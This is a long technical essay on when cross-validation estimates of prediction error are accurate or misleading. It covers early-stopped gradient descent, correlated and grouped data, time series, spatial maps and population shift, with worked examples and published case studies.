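Choosing the model with the lowest cross-validation error works well for ridge regression, even with many features. Gradient descent on a linear model resembles ridge regression, since stopping early also keeps the coefficients small and the predictions are also a matrix times the responses. But Patil, Wu and Tibshirani proved in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (2024) that generalised cross-validation estimates the error incorrectly at almost every stopping time when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations. Their proof assumes a linear truth and independent normal features, which should be an easy case.

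In the noiseless example above, with $n=p$ and a step of size 1/2, the formula gives a true error of $0.25+0.25=0.5$ after one step. The average leverage is 1/2 and the training error is 0.25, so generalised cross-validation gives $0.25/0.5^2=1$. This is the same as the error with no step, so the analyst would conclude that the step had achieved nothing, when it had halved the error. Leave-one-out gives the correct value of 0.5.

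Generalised cross-validation fails here because it is based on a leverage shortcut that does not hold for gradient descent. Suppose an analyst fits a ridge regression without observation $i$, then puts the observation back with its response replaced by the model's own prediction. The model already fits this artificial response perfectly, so refitting changes nothing, and the shortcut follows. In gradient descent, the artificial response matches the model's prediction only at the last step, so at earlier steps it pulls the coefficients away from their leave-one-out values. Patil and colleagues restored the equivalence by updating the artificial response at every step, and derived an exact but more complicated shortcut.

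They also proved that genuine leave-one-out estimates the error accurately along the whole path, even when the true relationship is not linear. The result requires well-behaved distributions and limits on the number and total size of the steps. It implies that stopping where the leave-one-out error is lowest gives a risk approaching that of the best stopping time. In a simulation with 3,000 observations and 6,000 features, leave-one-out stayed accurate throughout, while generalised cross-validation was far off.

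### The no-free-lunch argument

In 1996, David Wolpert raised a more fundamental objection to choosing models by cross-validation. If we average over all possible targets, picking the model with the highest cross-validation error works just as well as picking the one with the lowest.

Suppose there are three yes/no features and therefore eight possible inputs, each with a fixed label of 0 or 1. The analyst has seen the labels of five inputs and must predict the other three. There are $2^3=8$ ways to label the unseen inputs, all consistent with the data. A model's prediction for any one unseen input is right in four of these labelings and wrong in the other four. Every model therefore makes an average of 1.5 errors on the three unseen inputs across the eight labelings, including the models with the lowest and highest cross-validation error.

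The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on giving every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings have no pattern. With 30 yes/no features there are about a billion inputs, and any fixed rule has an error rate very close to 50% on nearly every labelling. If real problems were like this, a fixed rule would predict 100 new labels all correctly with probability $2^{-100}$. People regularly build models that predict new data far better than chance, so the uniform average does not describe the problems they work on.

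The gains and losses behind this average are also uneven. If two fixed rules make the same number of errors over all billion inputs, the one that does better on 100 observed inputs must do slightly worse on the rest. Choosing the rule with the higher observed error is then better, but only by at most about one error per ten million inputs. If one rule instead captures a real pattern and errs on 10% of inputs while the other errs on 50%, the better rule almost always has the lower score, and choosing the other would raise the error rate by 40 percentage points. The two strategies tie on average only because labellings where choosing the lower score loses slightly vastly outnumber those where it gains a lot.

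## What goes wrong when the observations are not independent?

Hospitals measure the same patients repeatedly, today's share prices resemble yesterday's, and neighbouring patches of forest have similar trees. In data like these, a held-out case is often related to some of the training cases, so the proof that cross-validation is right on average does not apply directly. The estimate may still be right, depending on how future cases relate to the data.

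### A criterion for dependent data

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) show in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* that cross-validation is unbiased if a held-out case and its training data have the same joint distribution as a future case and the data used to train the final model. The average loss is then the same for both. Like most authors, they ignore the slight difference in training size. The condition requires the training data to carry as much information about a held-out response as about a future one.

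Observations can meet this condition without being independent. Suppose a clinic measures a hormone in 50 patients, at five visits each. Every measurement is the sum of an overall mean, a patient effect with variance 9 and visit noise with variance 1. The model predicts a known patient's next value by averaging that patient's measurements in the training data, and a new patient's value by averaging all the measurements in the training data.

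1. Hold out a single visit. The model averages the patient's other four visits, so the expected squared error is $1+1/4=1.25$.
2. Hold out all five visits of one patient. The model has to use the overall average of the other 49 patients. The error is $9+1=10$, plus 0.19 for the uncertainty in that average.
3. In future use, a known patient has five earlier visits, which gives an error of $1+1/5=1.20$. A new patient has none, which gives an error of 10.18.

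| Future task | True error | Estimate, holding out visits | Estimate, holding out patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| New visit by a known patient | 1.20 | 1.25 | 10.19 |
| First visit by a new patient | 10.18 | 1.25 | 10.19 |

Each way of splitting gives a nearly perfect estimate for one task and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of about eight for the other. The correct split depends on how the clinic will use the model, which can't be determined from the dataset.

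Rabinowicz and Rosset point out that many researchers avoid ordinary cross-validation whenever their data are correlated, because they mistakenly believe it is always too optimistic in that case. When the clinic is predicting for patients it already knows, holding out whole patients would replace a good estimate with a very bad one.

### Correcting the estimate instead of the folds

When the condition fails, an analyst can either change the folds or keep them and correct the result. Rabinowicz and Rosset derive a correction for squared error. The expected squared error of a prediction $\hat y$ depends on the averages of $y$ and $\hat y$, their variances and their covariance. If held-out and future cases look alike when considered separately from the training data, only the covariance differs. The amount to add to the cross-validation estimate is therefore

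$$w=2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat y_{\text{held-out}},\,y_{\text{held-out}})-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat y_{\text{future}},\,y_{\text{future}})$$

For a linear method, each prediction is a weighted sum of training responses, so the analyst can calculate both covariances from the weights and an estimate of how the responses covary.

Suppose the clinic has only five patients with five visits each, and a simpler model predicts every value by the average of all the training visits. When the analyst holds out one visit, four of the 24 remaining visits belong to the same patient, and each has a covariance of 9 with the held-out value. The covariance between prediction and response is therefore $4\times9/24=1.5$. For a new patient it is zero, so the correction, which is twice the difference, is 3. The leave-one-out estimate averages 8.85, and adding 3 gives exactly the expected error on a new patient, 11.85.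 The uncorrected estimate is too low even though the model does not distinguish between patients, because the held-out patient's effect still shifts the training average.

The formula assumes that the model weights the training responses the same way for a future case as for a held-out one. It would not work for the first model, which switches to the overall average for new patients. For that model it would give $1.25+18=19.25$, the error of predicting a new patient's value from another patient's average.

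In a simulation with 400 observations in eight clusters, the true error for new clusters was 60.0. The corrected estimate averaged 60.1, whether Rabinowicz and Rosset supplied the true variances or estimated them from the data, while the ordinary cross-validation estimate was too low. They also tested the correction on a shop's sales records, using all the transactions of 100 customers to predict how much new customers would spend. The best of three models used only the product category. The corrected estimate ranked it first, but ordinary cross-validation ranked a model with more predictors, such as age and gender, above it. In data on Californian house prices, ordinary cross-validation instead underestimated the error of the smaller models most. Comparing models therefore does not reliably cancel the bias, which can favour either simple or complex ones.

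Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, show that the condition for unbiasedness holds for any loss function. They also extend the correction to losses of the form

$$\ell(\hat y,y)=L_1(\hat y)-L_2(\hat y)\,y+L_3(y)$$

This covers every loss for yes/no responses, because $y$ then takes only two values. The correction is the covariance between $L_2(\hat y)$ and $y$ for held-out cases, minus the same covariance for future cases. With squared error, $L_2(\hat y)=2\hat y$, which gives the earlier formula.

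The predictions of methods such as neural networks are not fixed weighted sums of the training responses, so Yuval and Rosset estimate the covariance by simulation. They fit a model that includes random group effects, use it to generate many artificial sets of responses, repeat the cross-validation on each, and measure how the held-out predictions vary with the responses. With 200 artificial datasets and ten folds, this takes 2,000 fits. For neural networks, they propose two shortcuts: starting each fit from the trained network, or refitting only its last layer. They expect both to underestimate the correction because they limit how much the predictions can change.

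Yuval and Rosset trained a network to detect smiles in about 2,000 photographs of 100 celebrities and tested it on 900 other celebrities. Over 200 repetitions, the correction removed most of cross-validation's bias. It also reduced the bias for a network that predicted which Airbnb properties in New York had hot water, but it worked less well there for a loss based on predicted probabilities than for 0–1 loss. In a simulated comparison of three logistic regressions, ordinary cross-validation on average ranked the models in reverse order, while the corrected estimate ranked them correctly.

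The correction is most useful when no split of the data matches the future task. But it depends on describing the correlations correctly and on future cases having the same overall distribution as the existing ones. Changing the folds is more common, partly because it requires no statistical model of the correlations.

### Several records from one person

Grouped cross-validation keeps all the records from one person in the same fold. It matches the task of predicting for new people, such as diagnosing a disease in patients who are not in the training data.

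Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, use an example with four people and one measurement, walking speed, to show the danger of splitting data by record. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and each person contributes ten identical records. If the analyst splits by record, the model can learn to recognise individuals rather than the disease, for instance that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 is healthy, and it appears to be 100% accurate. If the analyst holds out whole people, the slow healthy walker and the fast patient are hard to classify, and accuracy falls to about 50%.

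Saeb and colleagues then analysed real data from 30 people who carried a smartphone while walking, climbing stairs, sitting, standing or lying down. They used a random forest to identify the activity in each of the 10,299 records, which were 2.56 seconds long.

| People and folds | Error, splitting by record | Error, splitting by person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people, 2 folds | 2% | 27% |
| 30 people, 2 folds | about 2% | 9% |
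| 30 people, 30 folds | about 2% | 7% |

With two people and two folds, splitting by person means training on one person and testing on the other, so an error of 27% is unsurprising. The comparison in the last row is more informative because each model trained on 29 people. There, the error on new people was over three times the error estimated by splitting by record.

A simulation by Saeb and colleagues includes a separate group of new people, which these data lack. They generated healthy and sick people with personal differences in ten features, trained random forests to tell the healthy from the sick, and measured the true error on ten further people. Splitting by record greatly underestimated this error, while splitting by person came much closer. The gap was largest with four people and shrank as the number rose to 32, because individuals became harder to recognise.

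Saeb and colleagues also found that 28 of 62 published studies using wearable sensors or smartphones for clinical predictions had split their data by record. The median reported error was 5.6% in these studies and 13.0% in those that split by person. The studies had different tasks and data, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Grouping by person is still far from universal. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 review, found that 8.79% of studies used leave-one-subject-out cross-validation and 30.9% used k-fold cross-validation, which may or may not keep each patient's records in the same fold.

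### Can splitting by person mislead?

Max Little, who reviewed the paper for the journal, objected in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, that records can cluster by person and still be independent. If each record comes from drawing a person and then drawing a measurement from that person's own distribution, all the records are i.i.d. draws from one mixture, so ordinary cross-validation is valid. Holding out a person removes one component of the mixture from the training data, and the model may do badly simply because it has never seen such cases. In voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, Little found that features differed greatly between people but that successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated.

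The argument is correct for predicting further records from the same people, but a new patient is not part of the mixture that produced the training data. If the study recruited people at random from the target population, predicting a held-out person from the others is like predicting a future patient from the whole sample, except that the training data lack one person. That has only a small effect, as in the clinic example, where holding out a patient gave an estimate of 10.19 and the true error was 10.18. Saeb and colleagues made essentially this reply, and added that they would like the chance to bet against the stocks of companies that relied on splitting by record for diagnosis.

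Little's other objections are stronger. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can learn to detect age instead of disease, and splitting by person will not reveal this. He suggested running both kinds of cross-validation and treating an unexpected difference between their results as a sign that the model may be recognising individuals. He also warned that estimates from a few dissimilar people vary widely.

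A large number of records can make the error estimate look more precise than it is. With 10,299 independent records and an error rate of 7%, the standard error would be 0.25 percentage points. But if the records come from 30 people, and the model's error rate varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the average error rate is about $8/\sqrt{30}\approx1.5$ points. Collecting more records from the same people would not reduce it.

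Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, took a position close to Rabinowicz and Rosset's criterion. In his view, the analyst should hold out whole people if the model is for new patients, but later measurements if it will follow patients already in the training data. A random split by record would be wrong for the second task too, since the model could use a patient's later condition to predict an earlier one.

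Rabinowicz and Rosset also criticise holding out one group at a time, because groups can differ greatly in size and distribution. In their sales data, customers made between 5 and 1,025 transactions, so an average over all held-out transactions gives the largest customer 205 times the weight of the smallest. That average is suitable for estimating the error on a typical transaction, but estimating the error for a typical customer requires averaging within each customer first, then across customers.

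### Duplicates

An exact copy is the most extreme form of dependence. Suppose a dataset has coin-flip labels, and 20% of its records have one identical copy elsewhere in the data, with the same label. In ten-fold cross-validation, a record's copy is in the training data about 90% of the time, and a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier then predicts its label correctly. It is wrong on half of the other records, so the estimated error is

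$$0.5\times(1-0.2\times0.9)=0.41$$

instead of the true 0.5. Near-copies, such as successive frames of a video or two photographs of the same object, can have a similar effect on any model flexible enough to memorise its training data.

Analysts can delete the extra copies of a record or put all its copies in the same fold, but neither is right in every case. A spam filter will receive many more copies of messages from its training data, so a test without any such copies would underestimate how well it works.

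### Predicting the future from shuffled data

Observations close together in time often resemble each other. *Non i.i.d. data*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, demonstrates this with share prices. A decision tree predicts Chevron's opening price from the opening prices of four other energy companies on the same day. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average price in the test data.

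| How the data are split | Average $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Repeated random splits | 0.95 |
| First 75% for training, last 25% for testing | −2.22 |
| One quarter of the year held out at a time | −0.95 |
| Training only on days before the test period | −1.50 |

When the analyst shuffles the days, nearly every test day has a training day just before or after it, with similar prices for all five companies. The tree can then predict Chevron's price on the test day by reusing its price from that training day. It cannot do this when the test days come from a separate period.

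The effect can be large when a price follows a random walk, changing each day by an independent amount with variance 1. Over 1,000 days, the price has an expected variance of about $1000/6\approx167$ around its average. A model that copies the previous day's price has a squared error of 1, giving an $R^2$ of 0.99.

Now suppose the last $m$ days form the test period, and the model predicts the last training price throughout, which is the best possible forecast for a random walk. The squared error after $h$ days averages $h$, so over the whole period it averages about $m/2$. The expected variance within the test period is about $m/6$. The error is three times the variance, so even the best forecast has an $R^2$ of about −2, for a test period of any length.

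The negative scores in the table compare the tree with the average price of the test period, which nobody knows in advance, so they are weaker evidence against the tree than they seem. The last known price would be a fairer benchmark for a forecasting model. The time-aware splits still show that the score of 0.95 came from having neighbouring days in the training data.

### Forward-only testing and gaps

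A forecasting model should be tested only on data that come after its training data. With 1,000 days of data in five blocks of 200, forward-only testing works as follows.

1. Train on days 1–200 and test on days 201–400.
2. Train on days 1–400 and test on days 401–600.
3. Continue until the last model trains on days 1–800 and is tested on days 801–1,000.
4. Average the four test errors.

This approach never tests the first block, and the early models have little training data. If the average error after training on $m$ days is $0.10+5/m$, forward-only testing gives 0.113, ordinary five-fold cross-validation gives 0.106, and the final model's error is 0.105. That small difference is worth accepting to avoid an illusory $R^2$ of 0.95. A more serious limitation is that all the tests come from a single history, and scores can vary greatly between periods. In the share-price example, the forward-only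 $R^2$ had a standard deviation of 2.25 across test periods.

Sometimes the analyst also needs a gap between the training and test periods. Suppose the response is whether a price will rise over the next ten days, and the test period starts on day 201. The response for day 195 depends on prices up to day 205, which a forecaster on day 201 would not yet know. Dropping days 191–200 from the training data solves the problem.

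If the analyst also trains on days after the test period, gaps may be needed on both sides of it. Purged cross-validation, which Marcos López de Prado introduced for financial data in 2017, removes every training observation whose response overlaps in time with the test responses. It can also drop more data after the test period, called an embargo, in case the effects of events in that period persist. A 5% embargo on 1,000 observations removes the 50 that follow each test fold.

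The gap between the training and test data should also reflect how far ahead the model has to predict. A test on data from the day after the training period ends is too easy for a model that a company will retrain only once a year.

### When shuffling a time series is valid

Forward-only testing is not always necessary. In 2018, Christoph Bergmeir, Rob Hyndman and Bonsoo Koo showed that ordinary k-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own recent values, as long as the model's errors are uncorrelated. In the simplest case,

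$$y_t=\phi\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

Each row of the dataset contains a value $y_t$ and its predictor $y_{t-1}$. The values in neighbouring rows are correlated, but a forecaster will also know the previous value, so using it does not make the cross-validation error misleadingly low. The remaining danger is that the training rows contain information about the noise $\varepsilon_t$ in the held-out row.

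We can check this for leave-one-out with a stable series ($|\phi|<1$) and independent noise. The least-squares estimate of $\phi$ differs from the true value by

$$\hat\phi-\phi=\frac{\sum_s y_{s-1}\,\varepsilon_s}{\sum_s y_{s-1}^2}$$

where the sums run over the training rows. The bias in the cross-validation estimate comes from the average product of $\varepsilon_t$ and the prediction's error, $(\hat\phi-\phi)\,y_{t-1}$. Each term of the numerator contributes zero on average, because it pairs $\varepsilon_t$ with noise from another time, and whichever of the two comes later is independent of everything before it. The denominator also depends slightly on $\varepsilon_t$, since $y_t$ is a predictor in the next row, but this leaves a bias of order only $1/n^2$. The error from having to estimate $\phi$ is of order $1/n$, which is much larger.

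The argument fails if the noise is correlated over time, because the training rows then contain information about the held-out noise. This can happen when the model uses only yesterday's value but the value two days ago also matters. The result also does not apply to the share-price example, because the decision tree uses other companies' prices rather than Chevron's own past prices.

### A forest map that looked accurate

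Scientists often measure something at scattered locations and use satellite and climate data to predict it everywhere else. In an influential 2017 paper, David Roberts and colleagues argued that random folds make models of such data look more accurate than they are, and recommended blocked folds, which hold out whole regions at a time. Many analysts make the blocks larger than the distance over which measurements are correlated.

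Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, showed how much dependence between observations can matter. They used inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to calculate forest biomass (the mass of living trees per hectare) in squares one kilometre wide, then used a random forest to predict it from 9 satellite and 27 environmental variables. Biomass was correlated between places up to about 120 km apart.

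| Method | $R^2$ | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial clusters, each up to 150 km across | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82 |

Ploton and colleagues also held out single squares and removed all training data within a given radius of each one. $R^2$ fell from 0.50 with no data removed to about 0.15 with a 50 km radius, and to almost zero with radii above 100 km.

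A second model that used only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every distance. The satellite and climate variables were enough to locate a square to within about 25 km, and the full model had apparently used them as a proxy for location, predicting values similar to those nearby. Ploton and colleagues found the same pattern in a published global map of nematode worms, which had an $R^2$ of 0.86 with random folds, compared with 0.80 from coordinates alone.

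Analysts often check a model's errors for spatial patterns, but that check did not reveal the problem. The errors from random ten-fold cross-validation showed no such patterns because the model had reproduced the spatial patterns in the data by copying nearby values.

### The case against spatial folds

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argued in reply, in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, that a map's accuracy is its average accuracy over all locations, including those close to a measurement. Spatial folds test only predictions far from any training data, so they can make the map look less accurate than it is.

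To test this, they treated an existing biomass map of a 928 km by 1,642 km part of the Amazon as the truth. They drew 500 samples of 500 locations under each of three sampling schemes, fitted a random forest to each sample, and compared the cross-validation estimates with the true error over the whole map.

- **Locations on a regular grid or scattered at random.** Random ten-fold cross-validation was nearly unbiased. Both spatial methods overestimated the error.
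- **Locations in clusters.** Random folds underestimated the error, because each held-out location had close neighbours in the training data and most of the map did not. The spatial methods still overestimated it.

The worst overestimates came from excluding all training data within 350 km of each test location. For a location near the centre of the map, this removes about a quarter of the area. It can also remove every example of the local climate or soil, which forces the model to extrapolate. Ploton and colleagues had tried to prevent this by using only test locations where each predictor was within the range of the remaining training data. This check can miss locations where each value is ordinary but the combination is unusual.

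Wadoux and colleagues recommend measuring the true values at new locations chosen at random from across the whole map. The map's errors are a fixed set of numbers, so the average error in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole map. This holds even if neighbouring errors are strongly correlated or test locations lie close to training locations. However, the method requires new fieldwork, which may be prohibitively expensive in remote forests.

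Rabinowicz and Rosset's theory supports part of this argument. Ordinary cross-validation is valid if the sampled locations and the locations to predict are both random draws from the same area at the same time. It is too optimistic if the scientist uses this year's measurements to predict next year's map, because some of the random variation in this year's values will not recur.

### Matching the distances

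The distance between the predicted locations and the nearest measurements explains both sides' results. Suppose a quantity has variance 1, and its values at two locations $d$ km apart have a correlation of $e^{-d/50}$. The best linear prediction from the nearest measurement, $d$ km away, then has an expected squared error of $1-e^{-d/25}$.

- **Scattered.** A typical map location and a typical held-out measurement are both 20 km from the nearest training measurement.
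- **Clustered.** Held-out measurements are 5 km from the nearest training measurement, but a typical map location is 60 km away.

| Survey | True error of the map | Random folds | Excluding data within 150 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Clustered | 0.91 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

Random folds give an accurate estimate of the map's accuracy for the scattered survey but a badly wrong one for the clustered survey. The spatial method makes the map look useless in both cases, which is close to the truth only for the clustered survey.

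Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, recommend choosing folds to suit the area being mapped. Their preferred method arranges the folds so that the distances from held-out measurements to the nearest training data resemble those from map locations to the nearest measurement. This gives nearly random folds when the measurements are scattered, and larger, more separate folds when they are clustered. The aim is to reproduce the difficulty of the real task, and any remaining correlation between the folds is acceptable. Brenning and Suesse (2026) instead propose keeping the folds and weighting the held-out errors to resemble the prediction task.

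Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with four kinds of survey: scattered, missing some areas, clustered, and confined to a region separate from the prediction area. Over 100 repetitions, the matched folds gave reliable estimates for the first three. The evidence comes from one variable and one type of model, and Linnenbrink helped develop the matching method, so independent tests on other data would be valuable.

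In the fourth survey, every form of cross-validation, including blocked folds, underestimated the error. The new region had conditions that were absent from the training data, so no way of splitting the existing measurements could reproduce them. Linnenbrink and colleagues suggest reporting accuracy only for the part of the map where the predictors are about as similar to the training data as those of the held-out cases were in cross-validation. Within that part, the estimates were closer to the true error. This part of the map was much smaller with random folds than with the other methods, because the held-out cases had been so similar to the training data.

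## What if the model is used on data from a different population?

Cross-validation scores come entirely from the data at hand, so they cannot reflect a change that those data do not contain. Suppose a hospital has 500 scans, all from scanner A, and cross-validation correctly estimates that its model misclassifies 10% of such scans. Next year the hospital may keep scanner A, in which case the error will stay at 10%, or it may buy scanner B, on which the model misclassifies 50% of scans. The 500 existing scans are the same in either case, so cross-validation cannot distinguish the two, however the scans are split.

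The proof of unbiasedness fails here at its third step, which assumes that test observations come from the population the analyst cares about. If 20% of future scans come from scanner B and the error on scanner A stays at 10%, the overall error could be anything from 8% to 28%. Collecting more scans from scanner A would make the 10% figure more precise but would not narrow that range. The unsampled region in the Amazon experiment posed the same problem.

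### Changes in inputs, outcomes and records

A new population can differ in its inputs, in how outcomes depend on those inputs, or in how people record outcomes. If a readmission model is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, and 80% of the hospital's patients are younger, its overall error is 14%.

- The inputs change if another hospital adopts the model and 80% of its patients are older. The error within each age group stays the same, but the overall error rises to 26%. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
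- The relation between inputs and outcomes changes if the hospital starts visiting its older patients at home. Suppose the model predicts that all of them will return, and 70% used to do so. If the visits cut the return rate to 40%, the model is wrong for 60% of older patients instead of 30%.
- The recording changes if the hospital used to count only returns to its own wards and a health authority now counts returns to any hospital. Of 100 patients who live far away, perhaps 30 return to some hospital but only five to this one. A model that predicts no return for any of them had a recorded error of 5% and now has one of 30%, although the patients are no different.

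An analyst can detect a change in the inputs by comparing new patients' records with old ones, before anyone knows the outcomes. The other two changes can leave the inputs unchanged, so detecting them requires new outcomes. Faulty recording is especially easy to miss because the analyst tests the model against the same faulty records used to train it.

### Predicting remission in schizophrenia

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, measured how much accuracy a medical model loses when it is applied to patients from a different clinical trial. They used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,513 patients who had data at the start and after four weeks. One trial enrolled adults in a first episode of schizophrenia, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers.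 All five compared a drug with a placebo and used the same symptom scale.

Chekroud and colleagues wanted to predict which patients would be in remission after four weeks. They had 217 predictors, including psychiatric history, symptom scores, blood tests and the assigned treatment. They fitted an elastic net, a regression that combines the penalties of ridge regression and the Lasso, and chose among 400 settings by ten-fold cross-validation with ten repeats. Their main score was balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on patients in remission and its accuracy on patients not in remission, so guessing gives 0.5.

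| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients as used for fitting | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation within a trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The pattern was the same with other definitions of a good outcome and with random forests, although the random forests overfitted their training data even more. Pooling four trials gave the model more patients, and more varied ones, but did not improve its predictions for the fifth trial.

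Chekroud and colleagues suggest three explanations. The patients may have differed too much between trials, although the models transferred poorly even between the most similar ones. The trials may have collected too little data or left out relevant kinds, such as patients' social circumstances. Or outcomes may depend on features of the trial itself, such as its recruitment or treatment procedures. Every patient in a trial shares these features, so a model trained on that trial alone cannot learn their effect. Large companies ran all five trials to similar standards, so ordinary clinics should differ even more.

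Most of the drop came with cross-validation, which lowered the average score from 0.72 to 0.60. Testing on other trials lowered it by a further 0.06. Part of that 0.06 may be tuning bias, because the same folds were used to choose the settings and to score them. The tuning maximised AUC rather than balanced accuracy, which should reduce this bias but not remove it.

In *Why Validation Matters*, Chekroud (2018) reported an earlier version of the analysis, with 125 predictors and a different outcome. Ten-fold cross-validation gave balanced accuracies of 50% to 73.7%, but training on half of each trial and testing on the other half gave only 48% to 60.6%. The smaller training sets explain some of that difference, but these models were already weak on patients from their own trial.

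### Too many predictors, or trials that differ?

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, argue that having too many useless predictors is enough to explain the poor results. They gathered 18 placebo-controlled trials, including the original five, with 4,634 patients who had outcome data. They drew training and test patients at random from all the trials together, in the same numbers as Chekroud and colleagues had used when pooling four trials. Because both groups came from the same mix of trials, differences between trials could not cause a failure.

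Their basic model used 33 predictors: 30 symptom scores, age, sex and whether the patient received a drug. They then added random numbers as extra predictors to match the predictor totals in the original study.

| Method | 33 predictors | With useless predictors added |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Random forest | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The elastic net with useless predictors scored 0.54, the same as the pooled models in the original study. Accuracy can therefore be this low even when the trials do not differ.

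Hieronymus and colleagues also trained a combination of five methods on 17 trials at a time and tested it on the one left out. For 16 of the 18 trials, the score fell within the 95% range expected for random subsets of patients. If the trials were interchangeable and the comparisons independent, two or more would fall outside that range about 23% of the time, so this result is not evidence that the trials differ. The test was not fully independent, because they had tuned some of the methods on all 18 trials. They had also picked the 33 predictors partly because these looked promising in preliminary analyses. On three further trials that were not used for tuning, the combined model had a balanced accuracy of 0.68. Those trials had no placebo group and fewer dropouts, which may have made prediction easier.

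Useless predictors explain why the models were poor, but not why they scored higher within a trial than outside it, because they should reduce accuracy in both cases. Pooling also gave each model at least 1,032 training patients, compared with fewer than 450 in any fold of a single trial. If the trials were interchangeable, the pooled models should have done better than the within-trial ones, but they did worse. Either tuning bias inflated the score of 0.60 or the trials differed. Hieronymus and colleagues accept that their analysis does not rule out an effect of differences between trials.

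Models in this field can transfer to a different population. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models trained on 594 people with established schizophrenia and on 323 people with a first episode of psychosis. For remission after three months, cross-validated balanced accuracy was between 62.4% and 69%, and each group's models scored between 63.5% and 65.7% on the other group. Reducing the models to eight or nine variables hardly affected their performance, which fits the argument about useless predictors. Chekroud told Psychiatric News that his own results were not an indictment of prediction tools, and compared small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, which doctors know often do not lead to a treatment.

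### Google Flu Trends

The population can also change over time. In 2008 Google began estimating current flu levels from web searches, one to two weeks ahead of the official figures. It compared 50 million common queries with official data on flu-like illness and built a linear model from the 45 that matched best. According to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, early reports put the system's accuracy at 97%.

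Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic in the United States. Google updated the model that September with data from the start of the pandemic, and the updated model tracked the second wave better (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). In the 2012–13 season, the model greatly overestimated flu levels and put the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google recalibrated the model again, then stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

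A common explanation for the overestimates is that news coverage of flu led more people to search for it, which changed the relation between searches and illness. Even forward-only testing on earlier seasons could not have measured the effect of news coverage unlike anything in those seasons. But choosing 45 queries out of 50 million also makes chance matches more likely, as in the gene-expression studies, and such matches would have failed on new data even if people's behaviour had stayed the same.

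### Reweighting the test cases

If only the inputs change, an analyst can correct the estimate without any new outcomes. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each test loss by a weight that measures how much more common its inputs are in the new population than in the old one. With $\hat f_{-j(i)}$ for the fold model that did not train on observation $i$, the estimate is

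$$\hat R_{\mathrm{IW}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(X_i)\,\ell(\hat f_{-j(i)}(X_i),Y_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the densities of the inputs in the two populations, or their probabilities if the inputs are categories. The readmission model needs only two weights:

| Patients | Share in old hospital | Share in new hospital | Weight | Error |
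|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 10% |
| Older | 20% | 80% | 4 | 30% |

Ordinary cross-validation gives $0.8\times0.10+0.2\times0.30=0.14$. The weighted version gives

$$0.8\times0.25\times0.10+0.2\times4\times0.30=0.26$$

which is the error in the new hospital. The method works because averaging over the old population multiplies each loss by $p_{\text{old}}(x)$, which cancels the denominator of the weight and leaves $p_{\text{new}}(x)$. Sugiyama and colleagues use this to prove that the leave-one-out version is unbiased for a model trained on $n-1$ observations from the old population and used on the new one. The proof holds for any loss function and any fitting method, but it has three conditions.

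- The relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in both populations. If the model's error among older patients were 40% in the new hospital, the true error would be 34%, but the weighted estimate would still be 26%.
- The weights are finite. If the old hospital had no older patients, there would be no losses to multiply.
- The analyst knows the weights. In practice analysts estimate them from a sample of new inputs, which is easy for two age groups but hard for dozens of measurements.

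The weights also make the estimate noisier. With 100 independent test cases from the old hospital, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary estimate of the old hospital's error. Recording the outcomes of 21 patients in the new hospital would give about the same precision as the weighted estimate, without assuming that inputs and outcomes are related in the same way at both hospitals.

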